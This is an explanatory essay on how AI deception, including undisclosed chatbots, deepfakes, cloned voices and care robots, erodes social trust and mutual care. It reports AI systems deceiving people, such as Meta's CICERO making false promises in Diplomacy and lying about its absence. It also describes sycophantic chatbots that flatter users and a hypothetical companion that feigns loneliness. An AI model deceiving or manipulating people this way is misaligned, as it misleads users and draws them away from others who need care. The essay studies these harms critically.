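# How AI deception harms social trust and mutual care across a society

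## What AI deception, social trust and mutual care are

AI deception is behaviour or output of an artificial intelligence (AI) system that regularly produces false beliefs in people and serves a goal of the system, its maker or its user. Examples include a chatbot that passes for a human employee and a generated video that shows a politician saying things they never said.

Deception most directly harms whoever believes the falsehood, but it can also change how people treat others who had no part in it. Someone who fell for a fake may start to doubt honest strangers, accurate news reports or public bodies that do their job, and may become slower to help or to return help. Social trust is the expectation that people in general, including strangers, will mostly act honestly and decently. Mutual care is the practice of noticing and meeting one another's needs, including the needs of those who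 do the caring. Judging whether AI deception damages either one, and whether damage to mutual care is more than damage to trust, requires both evidence and clear definitions.

### Deception defined by its effects

In ordinary speech, deceiving someone means misleading them on purpose, and some scholars keep that condition. Chadwick and Stanyer (2021), in *Deception as a Bridging Concept*, count something as deception only when evidence shows that an intention to deceive led people to adopt false beliefs. This condition is hard to apply to AI because philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether AI systems have intentions.

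Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, define deception by what a system regularly does, which leaves open whether the system wants anything. By this definition, a system deceives when it systematically causes false beliefs in others as a means to some outcome other than saying what is true, such as winning a game or pleasing a user. Their best-known case is CICERO, which the technology company Meta built to play *Diplomacy*, a board game of alliances and betrayals. Meta had tried to make it "largely honest and helpful". Playing as France, CICERO agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised England that it would defend England there, then told Germany that they were ready to attack. Because CICERO made the promise after agreeing to the invasion, a later change of plan cannot explain it. In another game, CICERO went offline for ten minutes, and when a human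 player asked where it had been, it replied that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

Honest error is different. Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in a later survey also titled *AI Deception*, explain the boundary with invented citations. A model that has no access to the right reference may produce a plausible one that does not exist, which is a mistake. If the invented reference happens to impress users and earns good feedback, it is still a mistake, only a lucky one. It becomes deception when the system consistently produces such falsehoods in ways that win trust or sway decisions. They propose three signs that an investigator can look for:

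- the false output becomes likelier the more it benefits the system;
- it recurs, and strengthens, in similar situations;
- controlled changes to the output show that it really does alter what people believe and do, to the system's advantage.

None of these tests depends on intent, but the survey's formal definition still assumes that the system has a belief, because it requires the receiver's belief to differ from the system's own.

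The word "regularly" is important here, as a thought experiment in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) shows. One coin flip determines whether a program trades on insider information, and a second determines whether it admits or denies trading. One run in four ends with a trade and a denial, which looks just like a cover-up, although nothing in the program connects the denial to the trade. Over many runs the resemblance disappears, because the program denies trading just as often when it hasn't traded.

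Some cases are disputed. Park and colleagues count it as deception when a language model (a program that learns from large bodies of text to produce more text) repeats a popular misconception, such as that cracking one's knuckles may lead to arthritis. Shkolnikov objects that a model may favour a false sentence only because its training text did, much as someone might copy an error from Wikipedia. The objection seems right for a plain repeated error, which serves nobody's goal. It has less force against sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with and flatter its user at the cost of accuracy or good advice, because those falsehoods serve to win the user's approval. Deception also does not require a false statement. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) uses a stricter definition, in which the deceiver must intentionally cause the other party's decision and must not believe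 the false proposition that the other party believes, but even this definition covers omissions and true but misleading remarks.

Fraud that people commit with AI tools needs to be treated separately from deception by the AI itself. Shkolnikov points out that when a swindler generates a fake voice, the deceptive aim belongs to the swindler, unless the model itself selects the misleading behaviour for its effect. Park and colleagues also distinguish deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) from deception that a system has learned on its own. The broad definition of AI deception covers both because it includes the user's goals as well as the system's. But the two differ in who is to blame and what would help. For example, training a model to be more honest with its user would do little to stop a swindler who already knows that the voice is fake.

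### Simon's four forms and Natale's banal deception

Judith Simon, a philosopher at the University of Hamburg, also argues that deception does not require intent. In *Generative AI and Four Types of Deception*, on the Blog of the APA, Simon reasons that deception does the same damage whether or not anyone meant it, that outsiders often cannot tell, and that a test of intent makes it too easy for developers to escape responsibility. Simon draws on discrimination law, where one doctrine covers intentional discrimination by employers and another covers practices that hit one group harder, whatever the intent. Simon concedes that dropping intent blurs the line between being deceived and making a mistake.

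Simon's four forms differ in what the person gets wrong:

- **Who or what is on the other side.** A customer believes that a human agent is answering, and it is a chatbot. This is undisclosed AI, an AI system that takes part in an exchange without anyone telling the other party that it is an AI.
- **What the system is capable of.** In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a simple conversation program called ELIZA and found that users credited it with intelligence and empathy, even those who knew that it was only a program.
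- **What the content shows.** A scientific paper with invented references looks like the record of real research.
- **What the tool does.** Someone uses a chatbot as a search engine and takes its answer for a text that it found, when the system has composed a new one.

The forms of deception overlap. A client who mistakes a chatbot for a human psychotherapist will probably also credit it with an understanding that it lacks.

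ELIZA's users raise a difficulty for any definition that depends on false belief, because they knew what they were dealing with and responded to it socially all the same. The media scholar Simone Natale has a name for this. Banal deception, as Natale (2024), in *Digital media and the banalization of deception*, uses the term, covers deceptive mechanisms so ordinary a part of how a technology works that people no longer notice them as deception. The idea goes back to Natale (2021), in *Deceitful Media*, a book about AI and social life. One example is the way ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, displays its replies word by word, as though someone were spelling them out, which invites people to treat the software as a person. (The example is not a clean one. Language models do compose their text piece by piece, so the display is in one sense accurate, and what misleads is its likeness to a person talking.)

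Users take an active part in banal deception. Natale compares them to a cinema audience that knows it is watching projected light but accepts the illusion because it makes the film better. A human-sounding voice similarly makes a household assistant easier to live with. Natale does not conclude that these illusions are harmless, because people don't question a mechanism they don't notice, and they tend to overestimate how much control they have over the experience. Studies of trust that ask users whether they thought they were talking to a human will detect undisclosed AI but miss most of what Natale describes.

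### Trust, and two ways of getting it wrong

People rely on many things without trusting them. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the examples of relying on a chair not to collapse and on the temperature not to drop suddenly by twenty degrees. Most philosophers who work on the subject would not call either of these trust. The philosopher Annette Baier gave the most influential account of the difference in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), where she argued that trust depends on the other person's goodwill. Immanuel Kant kept such regular habits that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they were relying on his routine and not on his goodwill. Trust, unlike this kind of reliance, can be betrayed, and Baier's first approximation is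 that to trust is to accept being vulnerable to another person's possible but not expected ill will.

Baier argues that people accept the risk of harm that comes with trust because nobody can look after everything they value alone. Health, children, reputation and conversation all need other people's help, and anyone close enough to help with them can also do harm. One person therefore usually trusts another with a particular thing, and leaves them some discretion in looking after it.

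Critics have argued that goodwill is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* reports the objection that people trust strangers without supposing that the strangers wish them well in particular; it may be enough to presume that a stranger is committed to common decency. And a confidence trickster relies on the victim's goodwill without trusting the victim. The point about strangers matters most for social trust. Baier's own examples of social trust include falling asleep on a train among strangers and asking a stranger for directions in a foreign city. In both cases common decency is enough, even if the strangers don't like the traveller.

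Institutional trust is the expectation that bodies such as courts, agencies, news outlets and science do their work honestly and competently. It can differ from social trust, since someone may trust their neighbours but distrust the courts.

Misplaced trust is trust in a person, system or source that is not trustworthy in the matter at hand. An honest friend, for example, may be a poor source of medical advice. Misplaced trust can still be reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes justified trust, which rests for example on good evidence, from well-grounded trust, which is trust in someone who really is trustworthy. A convincing fake can leave a person with justified trust that is not well-grounded. Trust can also be misplaced when no harm follows. In *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, Pritchard argues that generative AI is an unsafe source of information, so trusting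 it is not a route to knowledge. On that view, a user who gets a correct answer from it has been lucky.

The opposite error is to distrust someone who deserves trust. One deception can cause both errors, usually one after the other. Suppose a company's customers believe they are writing to a human agent, but it is a chatbot. Until they find out, they may credit the agent with an understanding it does not have. Simon sees more than one possible result once they do. They may lower their trust in the chatbot to a level that fits what it can do, which is a harmless correction. Or they may lose trust in the company as a whole, or in communication across society, if they feel they can no longer tell people from machines. Fakes can have this effect even on people who never believed one, because knowing that fakes circulate is enough. The abstract of Simon's journal article, reprinted in the University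 of Hamburg's *Newly published* (2025), lists both misplaced trust and distrust as consequences. Sahebi and Formosa (2025) count an unjustified loss of trust among the problematic alternatives that AI-mediated communication creates on social media.

Whether a fall in trust is evidence of harm depends on whether the people or sources who lost it deserved to be trusted. Trust may also take longer to regain than to lose. Baier, in a lecture printed in The Tanner Lectures on Human Values, called it "easily wounded and not at all easily healed". This is a philosopher's observation, not a measurement, but if it is right, an overreaction to one exposed fake could last much longer than the fake itself.

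### Reciprocity and mutual care

Reciprocity means giving back to others for what they have given. In the standard statement of the idea, *The Norm of Reciprocity*, the sociologist Alvin Gouldner (1960) proposed that practically every society has a norm of reciprocity. Hénaff (2010), in *On the Norm of Reciprocity*, quotes its two minimal demands, that people should help those who have helped them and should not injure them. For example, a woman feeds her neighbour's cat after the neighbour has watered her plants. Gouldner treated reciprocity as a matter of degree, ranging from equal exchange to no return, and thought both extremes rare. He also warned against assuming that people who receive a benefit will always be grateful and repay it. A more powerful party, for example, can often take without returning.

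People can also repay help by helping someone else. Baier's traveller who asks a stranger for directions will probably never meet that stranger again, but thinks it right to give directions to the next person who asks. This reciprocity towards people in general is the kind most vulnerable to doubts about who the other person is.

Hénaff thinks that Gouldner's two demands leave out recognition, and illustrates this with an example from the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss. In cheap restaurants in the south of France, strangers who shared a table each had a small flask of wine with the meal, and each poured it into the other's glass. Nobody ended up with more wine or had needed help, but the strangers had recognized each other, and a conversation usually followed.

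People cannot look after one another through reciprocity alone, because some people cannot give back. According to *Reciprocity, Norm of*, an encyclopedia entry, Gouldner exempted the very young, the sick and the old from the norm, and a separate norm of social responsibility requires people to help those who depend on others. Gouldner came to think that reciprocity was not enough to hold a society together. In *Why Giving Without Receiving?*, an essay that the *Revue du MAUSS* published in 2008, he argued that there must also be a norm of beneficence, by which people should give something for nothing.

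Mutual care begins with noticing that someone may need help, as when a man sees that the curtains across the street are still drawn at noon and knocks on the door. It also includes care for the people who look after others. When a daughter is nursing her father through a long illness, a friend who sits with him for an afternoon so that she can sleep is caring for her as much as for him. Care is mutual across the group over time, not necessarily within each pair. The father may never care for his daughter in return, but she may one day need nursing herself and receive it from someone else. Care ethics, a branch of moral philosophy, starts from relationships of this kind.

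### A cloned voice on the telephone

Suppose a fraudster phones a woman using an AI program that has copied her grandson's voice from a recording. In that voice, the fraudster says that he has had a car accident, that he needs money within the hour, and that she must not tell his parents. She sends the money. Like Baier's confidence trickster, the fraudster relies on the woman's goodwill but has none towards her.

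Her *false belief* was that her grandson was on the line and in trouble, and it lasted until she reached him that evening. Her trust in the caller was misplaced throughout the call, even though the voice was one she had known for twenty years, which would once have been excellent evidence.

The *loss of trust* comes afterwards. She sensibly stops taking a familiar voice as proof of who is calling. If she also concludes that people in general are out to cheat her, her social trust has fallen. If she blames her bank for letting the payment through and stops believing what it tells her, she has lost institutional trust as well. Whether she is wrong to distrust the bank depends on what it did.

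The *loss of care* concerns what people do about a need. Some months later her grandson really is stranded, with a dead battery and a borrowed telephone. He calls from a number she does not know, she hangs up on hearing his voice, and he spends the night at the roadside. Care is also lost if she is so ashamed of having paid that she tells nobody and spends the weeks after the fraud without the company her family would have given her.

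## Whether harm to mutual care differs from harm to trust

The grandson with the dead battery spent the night at the roadside because his grandmother no longer trusted a familiar voice. In that case, the loss of trust caused all the damage to care. If every case worked this way, protecting trust would be enough to protect care. Some philosophical accounts of lying and honesty lean towards this view. Several writers on care robots and companion chatbots disagree, and think machines can damage care even among people who trust one another as much as ever.

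### The case that all the harm runs through trust

The philosopher Sissela Bok, author of *Lying* (1978), treats trust as a shared good that lies deplete. In a passage from a later book, reprinted in The Dish's *Quote For The Day* (2010), she compares trust to the atmosphere because damage to either accumulates and is hard to reverse. She considers some distrust indispensable, just as nobody could live on pure oxygen, but says too much of it "stifles cooperation". On this view, people stop helping one another because they have lost too much of the trust that made helping possible.

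Fullinwider, in *Sissela Bok on lying and moral choice in private and public life*, sets out the argument in two steps. First, if people did not usually tell the truth, you would have to check everything for yourself, and you could never learn how, because an education depends on trusting lesson books. Everyone therefore benefits when truth-telling is normal, but that gives nobody a reason to be honest, since a secret liar benefits from other people's honesty as well as from lying. The second step supplies the reason, which is that people who see nothing special about themselves cannot claim an exemption from a practice they want everyone else to keep up. Liars are free riders because they rely on other people's honesty without doing their own share.

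Fullinwider calls this second step a principle of reciprocity, or fair play, which complicates the view that trust is all that matters. Lies damage trust, but the reason not to lie is that people owe something to those whose honesty they depend on. This reciprocity is limited, though, because a person can do their whole share by not lying, without noticing or meeting anyone's needs.

The argument needs some adjustment for machines. Bok defines a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes in order to deceive, and a free rider is someone who could have contributed and didn't. A chatbot that passes for a human employee may be neither lying nor free riding. The company that deploys it can be a free rider, because it profits from its customers' assumption that whoever writes like a person is one, and weakens that assumption.

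*Honesty and Its Limits* (Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward, 2026) ties honesty to trust even more closely. It defines an act as honest to the extent that it gives the other person objective reasons to trust that the agent will do their part in whatever the two are doing together. A dishonest act gives objective reasons for distrust. A reason is objective if a well-meaning bystander who knew all the facts would consider it when advising the person whether to trust the agent. In one example, Melanie helps her victim and speaks to him cooperatively because she plans to steal all his money later. He trusts her more with each kindness, but a bystander who knew of the plan would tell him not to. Melanie's help is therefore part of the deception, and the victim's growing trust doesn't show that she has treated him honestly.

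The definition corrects an earlier one by Howard and Laskowski (2026), in which an honest act vindicates trust that the other person is already entitled to. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues object that honesty can also create trust. For example, a man notices that a draft contract gives him 17% of his new partner's profits, remembers that they agreed on 16%, and points out the mistake. She was not entitled to expect this of him, but she now has a reason to trust him more.

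The definition applies to any shared activity, so someone could use it to treat mutual care as part of trust. Looking after one another is a shared activity, and a friend who never visits gives the others a reason not to count on him. Harm to care would then be harm to people's reasons for trusting one another in that activity.

I think harm to mutual care differs from harm to trust, because trust concerns what people can expect from others, while care is something they do. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues accept that someone who keeps a promise grudgingly has acted honestly, and that kindness sometimes conflicts with honesty and may justify departing from it. In a town where everybody kept their promises but nobody looked in on a neighbour, people would have excellent reasons to trust one another's word but would get little care.

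The account is also limited when applied to machines. It adopts Baier's distinction between trust and reliance, and on that basis applies honesty and dishonesty only to things that it makes sense to treat as persons. If a chatbot is just a tool, any dishonesty belongs to the people who make or use it. The account then cannot describe a case in which a machine draws people away from one another without anyone having been dishonest.

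### Care as a practice, and what society owes its carers

The ethicist Aimee van Wynsberghe argues that reciprocity is a value in its own right, and that robots designed to appear reciprocal put it at risk. The argument draws on the care ethicist Joan Tronto, who divides care into four phases. Take the man who sees that the curtains across the street are still drawn at noon:

1. *Caring about* is noticing the need. He sees the curtains and wonders whether his neighbour is ill.
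2. *Taking care of* is accepting responsibility. He decides to go over himself, and does not assume that somebody else will.
3. *Care-giving* is the work. He finds her in bed with a fever and makes soup.
4. *Care-receiving* is the response, and what the carer learns from it. She tells him that she isn't hungry but would like some company, so he sits down.

In the last phase, care becomes something two people do together. A patient who says that a position hurts is responding to care but not repaying it, so this is still not reciprocity. Van Wynsberghe uses reciprocity to mean giving back to those who give care. Between two people, it restores some power to the one who would otherwise only receive, and across a society it is a duty to carers in general. Tronto reasons that everyone needs care at some point, so a society should not punish carers economically for providing it. The philosopher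 Eva Kittay asks for institutions that let carers do their work without falling behind in the competition for social benefits. One example would be a pension scheme that credited the years a daughter spent nursing her father.

None of this is an expectation about other people's honesty. A society could fail in its duty to carers through low wages and exhausting shifts even if everyone told the truth.

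### What a machine must pretend in order to give back

Robot designers became interested in reciprocity because it makes machines easier to accept. Nyholm (2023), in *Social Robots and Society*, describes a debate in which some researchers want robots to be able to reciprocate and cite evidence that people enjoy computer programs that return favours. Robert Sparrow and Linda Sparrow (2006) hold instead that a relationship is meaningful only between beings capable of reciprocal affect and concern.

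Van Wynsberghe argues that a robot carrying out a command is not returning a favour, although it can look that way. On this view, designers who want reciprocity therefore aim for the appearance of it, and they succeed only if users falsely believe that the machine can give back or deserves something back. In one project, older adults who had to help a care robot called Hobbit came to believe that they and the robot supported each other. Owners of Roomba vacuum cleaners, which nobody designed as companions, have felt an urge to do something nice for the machine because it works for them every day. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, take up the argument and add that repaying a machine may take time or energy that could have gone into repaying a person.

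Such a robot need not deceive its user. In *An Ethical Evaluation of Human–Robot Relationships*, de Graaf (2016) observes that people can act as if something were real while knowing that it isn't, as children do with dolls. An owner who gives the vacuum cleaner a day off as a joke believes nothing false. De Graaf also doubts that deception is the right thing to worry about, because people mask their feelings to spare others or keep the peace, and much of social life is performance. If a robot serves its user well and the user is satisfied, she sees no problem with deception.

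Van Wynsberghe replies that the fact that people deceive one another does not justify building more deception into machines. Bok's work suggests another reply. Because liars easily justify their lies and the people they lie to almost never find them justified, Bok proposes asking whether a reasonable public would accept a given lie if it knew about it. A user who is happy with a robot only because they misunderstand it has not accepted the deception. De Graaf's objection does succeed for users who understand the robot and are still happy with it, since they have accepted it.

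Even then, it succeeds only for the user. When a tired nurse smiles at a patient, she is performing, but a colleague may notice that she is tired and take over for an hour. A robot that performs care has no such need for anyone to meet. A user's satisfaction also doesn't show how the user's friends and relatives have fared. De Graaf leaves room for both points. She treats the misplaced trust that counterfeit emotions could create as a separate discussion, and worries that robots could end the need for care visits and make people less willing to deal with the complexity of real relationships. Her position is closer to van Wynsberghe's than it first appears, since both fear that machines will replace human contact.

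Being more open about what the machine is would solve only part of the problem. Earp and colleagues describe a dilemma for designers of AI friends. If they often remind the user that the friend's kindness depends on programming and payment, the user may be disappointed that it "doesn't really care". If they rarely do, the user may believe that it does care and confide more than they otherwise would.

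### Taking money, time and goodwill from human carers

Van Wynsberghe's second argument is that robots reduce the *ability* of society as a whole to give back to carers. Money spent on making, installing and maintaining robots is not spent on hiring and training care workers. Those workers must spend part of their training learning to manage the machines, and a robot whose advice differs from theirs may cast doubt on their expertise. Van Wynsberghe also fears that robots could reduce people's *willingness* to give back. If owners can feel that their vacuum cleaner has earned a rest, hospital staff might feel the same about a delivery robot and end up looking after a machine that was meant to relieve them.

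Only some of this harm depends on deception. If everyone involved knew what the machine was and what it could do, staff would no longer think the delivery robot needed a break, and the harm from that belief would disappear. But the budget would stay the same. A care home that bought a plainly labelled machine in place of a night nurse would still have one nurse fewer, however well the residents understood the machine. Residents who got what they needed from it would also have fewer chances to know a nurse and feel grateful to her. Honesty about the machine would not prevent these harms, because they come from substituting it for a nurse.

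Deception can also lead to substitution. Suppose a town council believes a sales brochure that describes a talking robot as company for lonely residents, and cancels the weekly visits it paid for. The residents lose the visits even if only the council was deceived.

The argument about resources is weaker as a prediction than it sounds. Van Wynsberghe gives no spending figures and assumes that robots and carers compete for the same money. They often will, but some machines that cost money also help carers directly. Van Wynsberghe recommends two of these, powered suits that take the strain when nurses lift patients and remote-presence robots that let staff work at a safe distance during a pandemic. Earp and colleagues also point to places with too few carers, and to disasters after which thousands of people need support at once. The harm arises when a machine replaces people who would otherwise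 have come, not when it comforts someone whom no human would have reached.

### Whether practice with machines makes people kinder

Dale (2025), in *Robots, Wrasse, and the Evolution of Reciprocity*, argues that reciprocity evolved because it fostered cooperation in human groups, and that this helps to deflect van Wynsberghe's objections to designing robots for reciprocity. Dale seems to mean that if reciprocity exists for the sake of cooperation, a robot that uses it to work well with people is using it properly, not corrupting it.

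But why a trait evolved does not determine what it is worth now. Parents' love presumably evolved because it kept children alive, though parents don't value it only for that. Dale's point is a stronger objection to someone who values reciprocity partly for its results. That person needs to know whether exchanging favours with machines makes people more or less cooperative with one another, and they cannot learn that from a theory of evolution.

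Dale also distinguishes direct reciprocity, in which I help you because you helped me, from indirect reciprocity, in which people help those who have helped others. In laboratory experiments with children, *Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity in Child-Robot Interactions* (2025) found that indirect reciprocity extends to children and robots who have to coordinate with each other. The children's behaviour gave a simple learning program, which tries out actions and favours those that earn rewards, enough information to learn to cooperate. In the accompanying models, whether such programs learned to cooperate depended heavily on the strategies the humans used. These results support Dale's view that designers should take both kinds of reciprocity into account, but they leave open whether the children went on to treat other children better.

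The same gap affects the more general hope that people who practise kindness on machines will be kinder to one another. Earp and colleagues think this is possible, because an AI companion that behaves as though it had needs may give its user practice in responding to them, and someone shy or anxious may feel safe rehearsing with it. They say that whether it works will depend largely on the design. Van Wynsberghe doubts that the skills would carry over, because a robot needs charging and software updates, and it obeys. Someone who has spent years looking after an obedient robot may be poorly prepared to care for a father who refuses his medicine.

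Earp and colleagues also report an opposing worry from the philosopher Shannon Vallor, that carers who hand their work to robots may lose the chance to develop empathy and reciprocity, which people develop partly by giving care. Both the hope and the worry assume that practice maintains people's ability to care. If so, a machine will do good when it gives practice to someone who would otherwise have had none, and harm when it replaces care that a person would have given.

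### Harm to people who never use the machine

Much of the debate about robots concerns one machine and one user. Recent work on chatbots pays more attention to everyone else in the user's life. Earp and colleagues define the care function of a relationship as providing benefits in response to need without expecting direct compensation, and contrast it with the transaction function, in which each side expects a fair return. Caring *about* someone therefore differs from caring *behaviour*. A nurse may feed and wash a patient because it is her job, whether or not she has also come to care about him. (This model places the repayment of favours mostly under transaction, whereas van Wynsberghe places giving back to carers at the centre of care. The two accounts are compatible, provided that nobody takes "reciprocity" to mean the same thing in both.)

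An AI companion shows caring behaviour without caring about anyone, as part of a transaction between the user and the company. It also responds patiently at all hours. Earp and colleagues fear that users will come to judge human carers by this standard, and they cite early evidence that people who get immediate help from AI agents come to expect it from human agents too. If a chatbot has changed what a father expects, his daughter may seem neglectful when she answers his message two hours later, after her shift, even though she has done nothing differently and may never have used the chatbot.

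Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026), in *Affective AI Safety*, class such losses as relational harms, which arise when AI systems change people's attachments in ways that make reciprocal relationships harder. They distinguish three dimensions: the user's one-sided attachment to the system; the displacement of human relationships and the weakening of the abilities these require; and the harm to third parties. Suppose a man tells a chatbot about a quarrel with his sister, it assures him that he was right, and he decides not to call her. She loses a chance to reconcile, and she cannot dispute the chatbot's account of the quarrel because she does not know that it gave one.

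This case involves deception, at least if the chatbot agreed with him because agreement pleases users. Such sycophancy gives people false beliefs about who was at fault, and experiments have tested whether it makes them less willing to make up with the other person. A chatbot can also displace human company without giving anyone a false belief. The man might correctly think that an evening with the chatbot is easier than one with his sister. Ifländer and colleagues treat both sycophancy and displacement as harms from systems that engage with human emotion, but only sycophancy harms people by deceiving them.

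They also doubt that disclosure would do much good, because a rational intervention can hardly correct an emotional state. They cite research in which some users still believed a chatbot was human after being told it wasn't. However, their account is mainly a taxonomy, and the studies they cite on third parties mostly describe changes in users' attitudes and habits, so finding out how much the sisters lose would require evidence from the sisters themselves.

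### Can care decline while trust stays intact?

Harm to mutual care can differ from harm to trust, and it did so long before AI. Baier warned in The Tanner Lectures on Human Values that trust can coexist with exploitation that nobody notices for years because it is "bland and friendly". For example, a family and its live-in carer might trust each other completely, and never lie to each other, even though nobody looks after the carer or gives her an afternoon off.

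Suppose a woman gives her elderly father a companion device. He enjoys it and stops complaining of loneliness, so she visits once a month instead of every week. He stops eating properly, which she would have noticed if she still came weekly. Tronto's first phase of care, noticing the need, has failed, although father and daughter trust each other as much as before.

Someone who thinks that all harm occurs through trust could reply that the daughter trusted the device to notice problems it cannot detect, so the fault was misplaced trust. That may well be true of many real families. But suppose she knew the device could not detect such problems and still visited less often because he seemed content. Care would then have declined without anyone's trust being misplaced. However, no one would have been deceived either, so this version illustrates substitution rather than AI deception.

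A better test would need a deception that reduces care without changing how far people trust one another. Suppose a companion chatbot tells its user that it feels sad and lonely when she is away. She believes it, stays in to comfort it, and cancels an evening with a friend whose mother has just died. Her false belief is about who needs her. She still trusts her friend, people in general and public institutions as much as she did that morning. Her mistake might be called misplaced care, by analogy with misplaced trust. (The example assumes, as Earp and colleagues do, that present AI systems cannot suffer. If the chatbot really were lonely, she would have faced a hard choice between two needs.)

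The damage need not be a loss of trust, even though she trusted the chatbot in the sense that she believed what it told her. Every successful deception involves trust in that sense, because being deceived means believing something. If she learned the next day that the chatbot felt nothing, and stopped believing it, her beliefs would be correct again, but her friend would still have spent the evening alone.

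### Can trust decline while care stays intact?

Among people who know one another, mutual care can often survive a loss of trust. After a fraud with a cloned voice, a family might agree on a password for emergencies. They would trust voices less but look after one another as well as before, perhaps better if the fright made them call more often. People who think their council is corrupt may still take turns sitting with a sick neighbour. A nurse dresses a wound even if she suspects the patient is lying about how he got it. Gouldner's norm of beneficence fits such cases because it does not depend on expecting anything in return.

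In each of these examples, the helper can see the need or knows the person in need. The nurse does not have to believe the patient's story, because she can see the wound. But someone who reads a stranger's online appeal for money has only the appeal to go on, and if enough appeals are fake, a kind reader may decide to ignore them all. That reader may be as willing to help as ever but can no longer tell who needs help, so people in real trouble don't get it.

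Care for strangers therefore depends on trust much more than care for neighbours or relatives does. But closeness protects people only when others know who they are. The grandmother still cared about her grandson, but she could not tell him from a stranger on the telephone that night.

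## Models of how deception spreads distrust

A short calculation with made-up numbers illustrates how separate frauds can add up until even a kind reader ignores every online appeal.

### When a plea for help is worth the risk

Suppose a woman reads a stranger's plea for money and thinks there is a chance *q* that it is fake. She places a value *v* on helping a real person, and she would lose *L* if the plea fooled her, counting both the money and the humiliation. On average, helping gains her (1 − *q*)*v* and costs her *qL*. The gain is larger, and she helps, when

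*q* < *v* / (*v* + *L*)

With *v* = 50 and *L* = 200, her threshold is 50/250, or 20%. A man who faces the same loss but values helping a stranger at only 20 has a threshold of 20/220, or about 9%. If both believe that 10% of pleas are fake, she helps and he doesn't.

Deception raises *q*, which is a loss of trust. Weaker concern for others lowers *v*, which is a loss of care. Either loss can leave a plea unanswered, so measuring how much help people give is not enough to tell whether care has declined as well as trust.

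Suppose the woman sees 900 genuine pleas and 100 fake ones. One more fake barely changes the odds, but when the number of fakes reaches 226, *q* passes 20% and she stops answering all pleas, including the 900 genuine ones. Each fraudster has contributed a little to a loss that falls mostly on people the fraudsters never dealt with. In a real population, thresholds would differ, so people would stop helping gradually. People would also act on what they believe *q* to be, so alarming news about fakes could reduce help even if the number of fakes stayed the same.

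Checking can restore some of the help. Suppose 25% of pleas are fake, which is too many for the woman to help blindly, but she can give up 10 to find out for certain whether a plea is genuine. Checking first and helping only real people is worth 0.75 × 50 − 10 = 27.5 to her, and 5 to the man. If checking means giving up 20, it is still worth 17.5 to her, but he would lose 5, so he does nothing. As checks become more burdensome, only people who care a great deal keep helping.

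The calculation assumes that people can't spot a fake by looking and that they decide whether to help by comparing expected gains and losses. Someone who gives out of duty, following Gouldner's norm of beneficence, may help at any *q*.

### How fakes weaken genuine evidence

In *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2021), the philosopher Don Fallis similarly argues that deepfakes reduce how much information videos carry to viewers. *Real Fakes* (Harris, 2022) explains the idea with Fallis's comparison to snakes. Coral snakes are venomous, and some harmless king snakes have very similar colouring. The colouring is a reliable sign of venom where only coral snakes live, but a weaker one where king snakes live too, even though the coral snakes are just as venomous there.

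The strength of a sign depends on how many times more likely it is to appear when the thing it indicates is true than when it is false, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a viewer thinks there is a 5% chance that a certain politician took a bribe, and then sees a video of him taking it. Such a video has a 20% chance of surfacing if he is guilty but only a 0.1% chance if he is innocent, because a convincing fake would need a film studio. The video is 200 times more likely if he is guilty, so it should raise the viewer's estimate from 5% to about 91%.

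Now suppose anyone can make a convincing fake, and the chance of such a video appearing if he is innocent rises to 4%. The likelihood ratio falls to 5, and the video should raise the viewer's estimate to only about 21%. This holds even if the video is genuine and the viewer has never believed a fake.

How much information videos lose depends on the number and kind of fakes. Atencia-Linares (2022), in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, accepts that deepfakes may produce more false alarms but argues that the threat "might still be negligible". In the example, if fakes raised the chance of a video of an innocent politician only from 0.1% to 0.2%, the viewer's estimate would still reach 84%.

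Harris adds that only convincing and relevant fakes do this damage. Most deepfakes in 2022 were pornographic, and they did little to weaken the value of a video as evidence of what a politician said. Few people would fake a video of a politician saying a platitude, so such a video remains good evidence, while a video of the same politician using a slur is more doubtful. If the same holds for private messages, requests for money will lose credibility long before small talk does, making it harder for people who need help to get it.

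Harris also concludes that fakes can do harm even if none exist, as long as they are likely to exist. If anyone could forge banknotes, a banknote would be poor proof of its own value even before anyone had forged one. But the mere possibility of a fake can't be enough, because people have always been able to lie, and others still learn a great deal from what they say.

A person can also be right and still lack knowledge. Matthews and Kidd, in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Deepfakes*, imagine a radiologist who correctly finds no tumour in a scan, unaware that a hacker has added fake tumours to every other scan in the batch. She is right only because she happened to pick up the one untouched scan. (The hacking is realistic, since researchers in Israel made fake scans of this kind in 2019 to test radiologists.)

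### The cost of checking spreads through institutions

Ferrara (2026), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, is more concerned with the institutions that have to check the evidence. Fake content makes fake identities more convincing, and a fake identity that can hold a conversation is more convincing still. Courts, banks, newsrooms and election offices then have to sort the real from the fake, often in a hurry. Many of their procedures rest on assumptions that cheap fakes undermine:

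- a familiar face or voice shows who someone is;
- official-looking paperwork is hard to forge;
- a human has time to review whatever is important;
- a correction will reach the people who saw the falsehood.

Ferrara calls the extra effort of verification an "epistemic tax". For example, a company phones back to confirm every large payment, and a newspaper holds a true story for a day while it authenticates the footage. This burden falls on honest people too. The extra checks can also reduce care directly. If a benefits office responds to forged documents by asking every applicant to appear in person, a daughter who cannot leave her sick father alone may lose the support meant for her.

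Ferrara writes that societies under this pressure can fail by believing convincing fabrications or by believing nothing, including true evidence. The paradox of the title is that societies "may rationally discount digital evidence altogether". The argument doesn't support "altogether". In the bribery example, a viewer who knew how common fakes were would discount the video heavily, but should still raise her estimate of the probability of guilt from 5% to 21%. Ignoring the video completely would be rational only if it were equally likely to appear whether or not the politician was guilty. Rational people seem more likely to search harder for proof than to refuse to believe anything, and in one economic model, readers value a trusted newspaper more as fakes become harder to spot. Ferrara's cases from 2023 to 2025 illustrate the mechanisms but don't measure the size of the tax.

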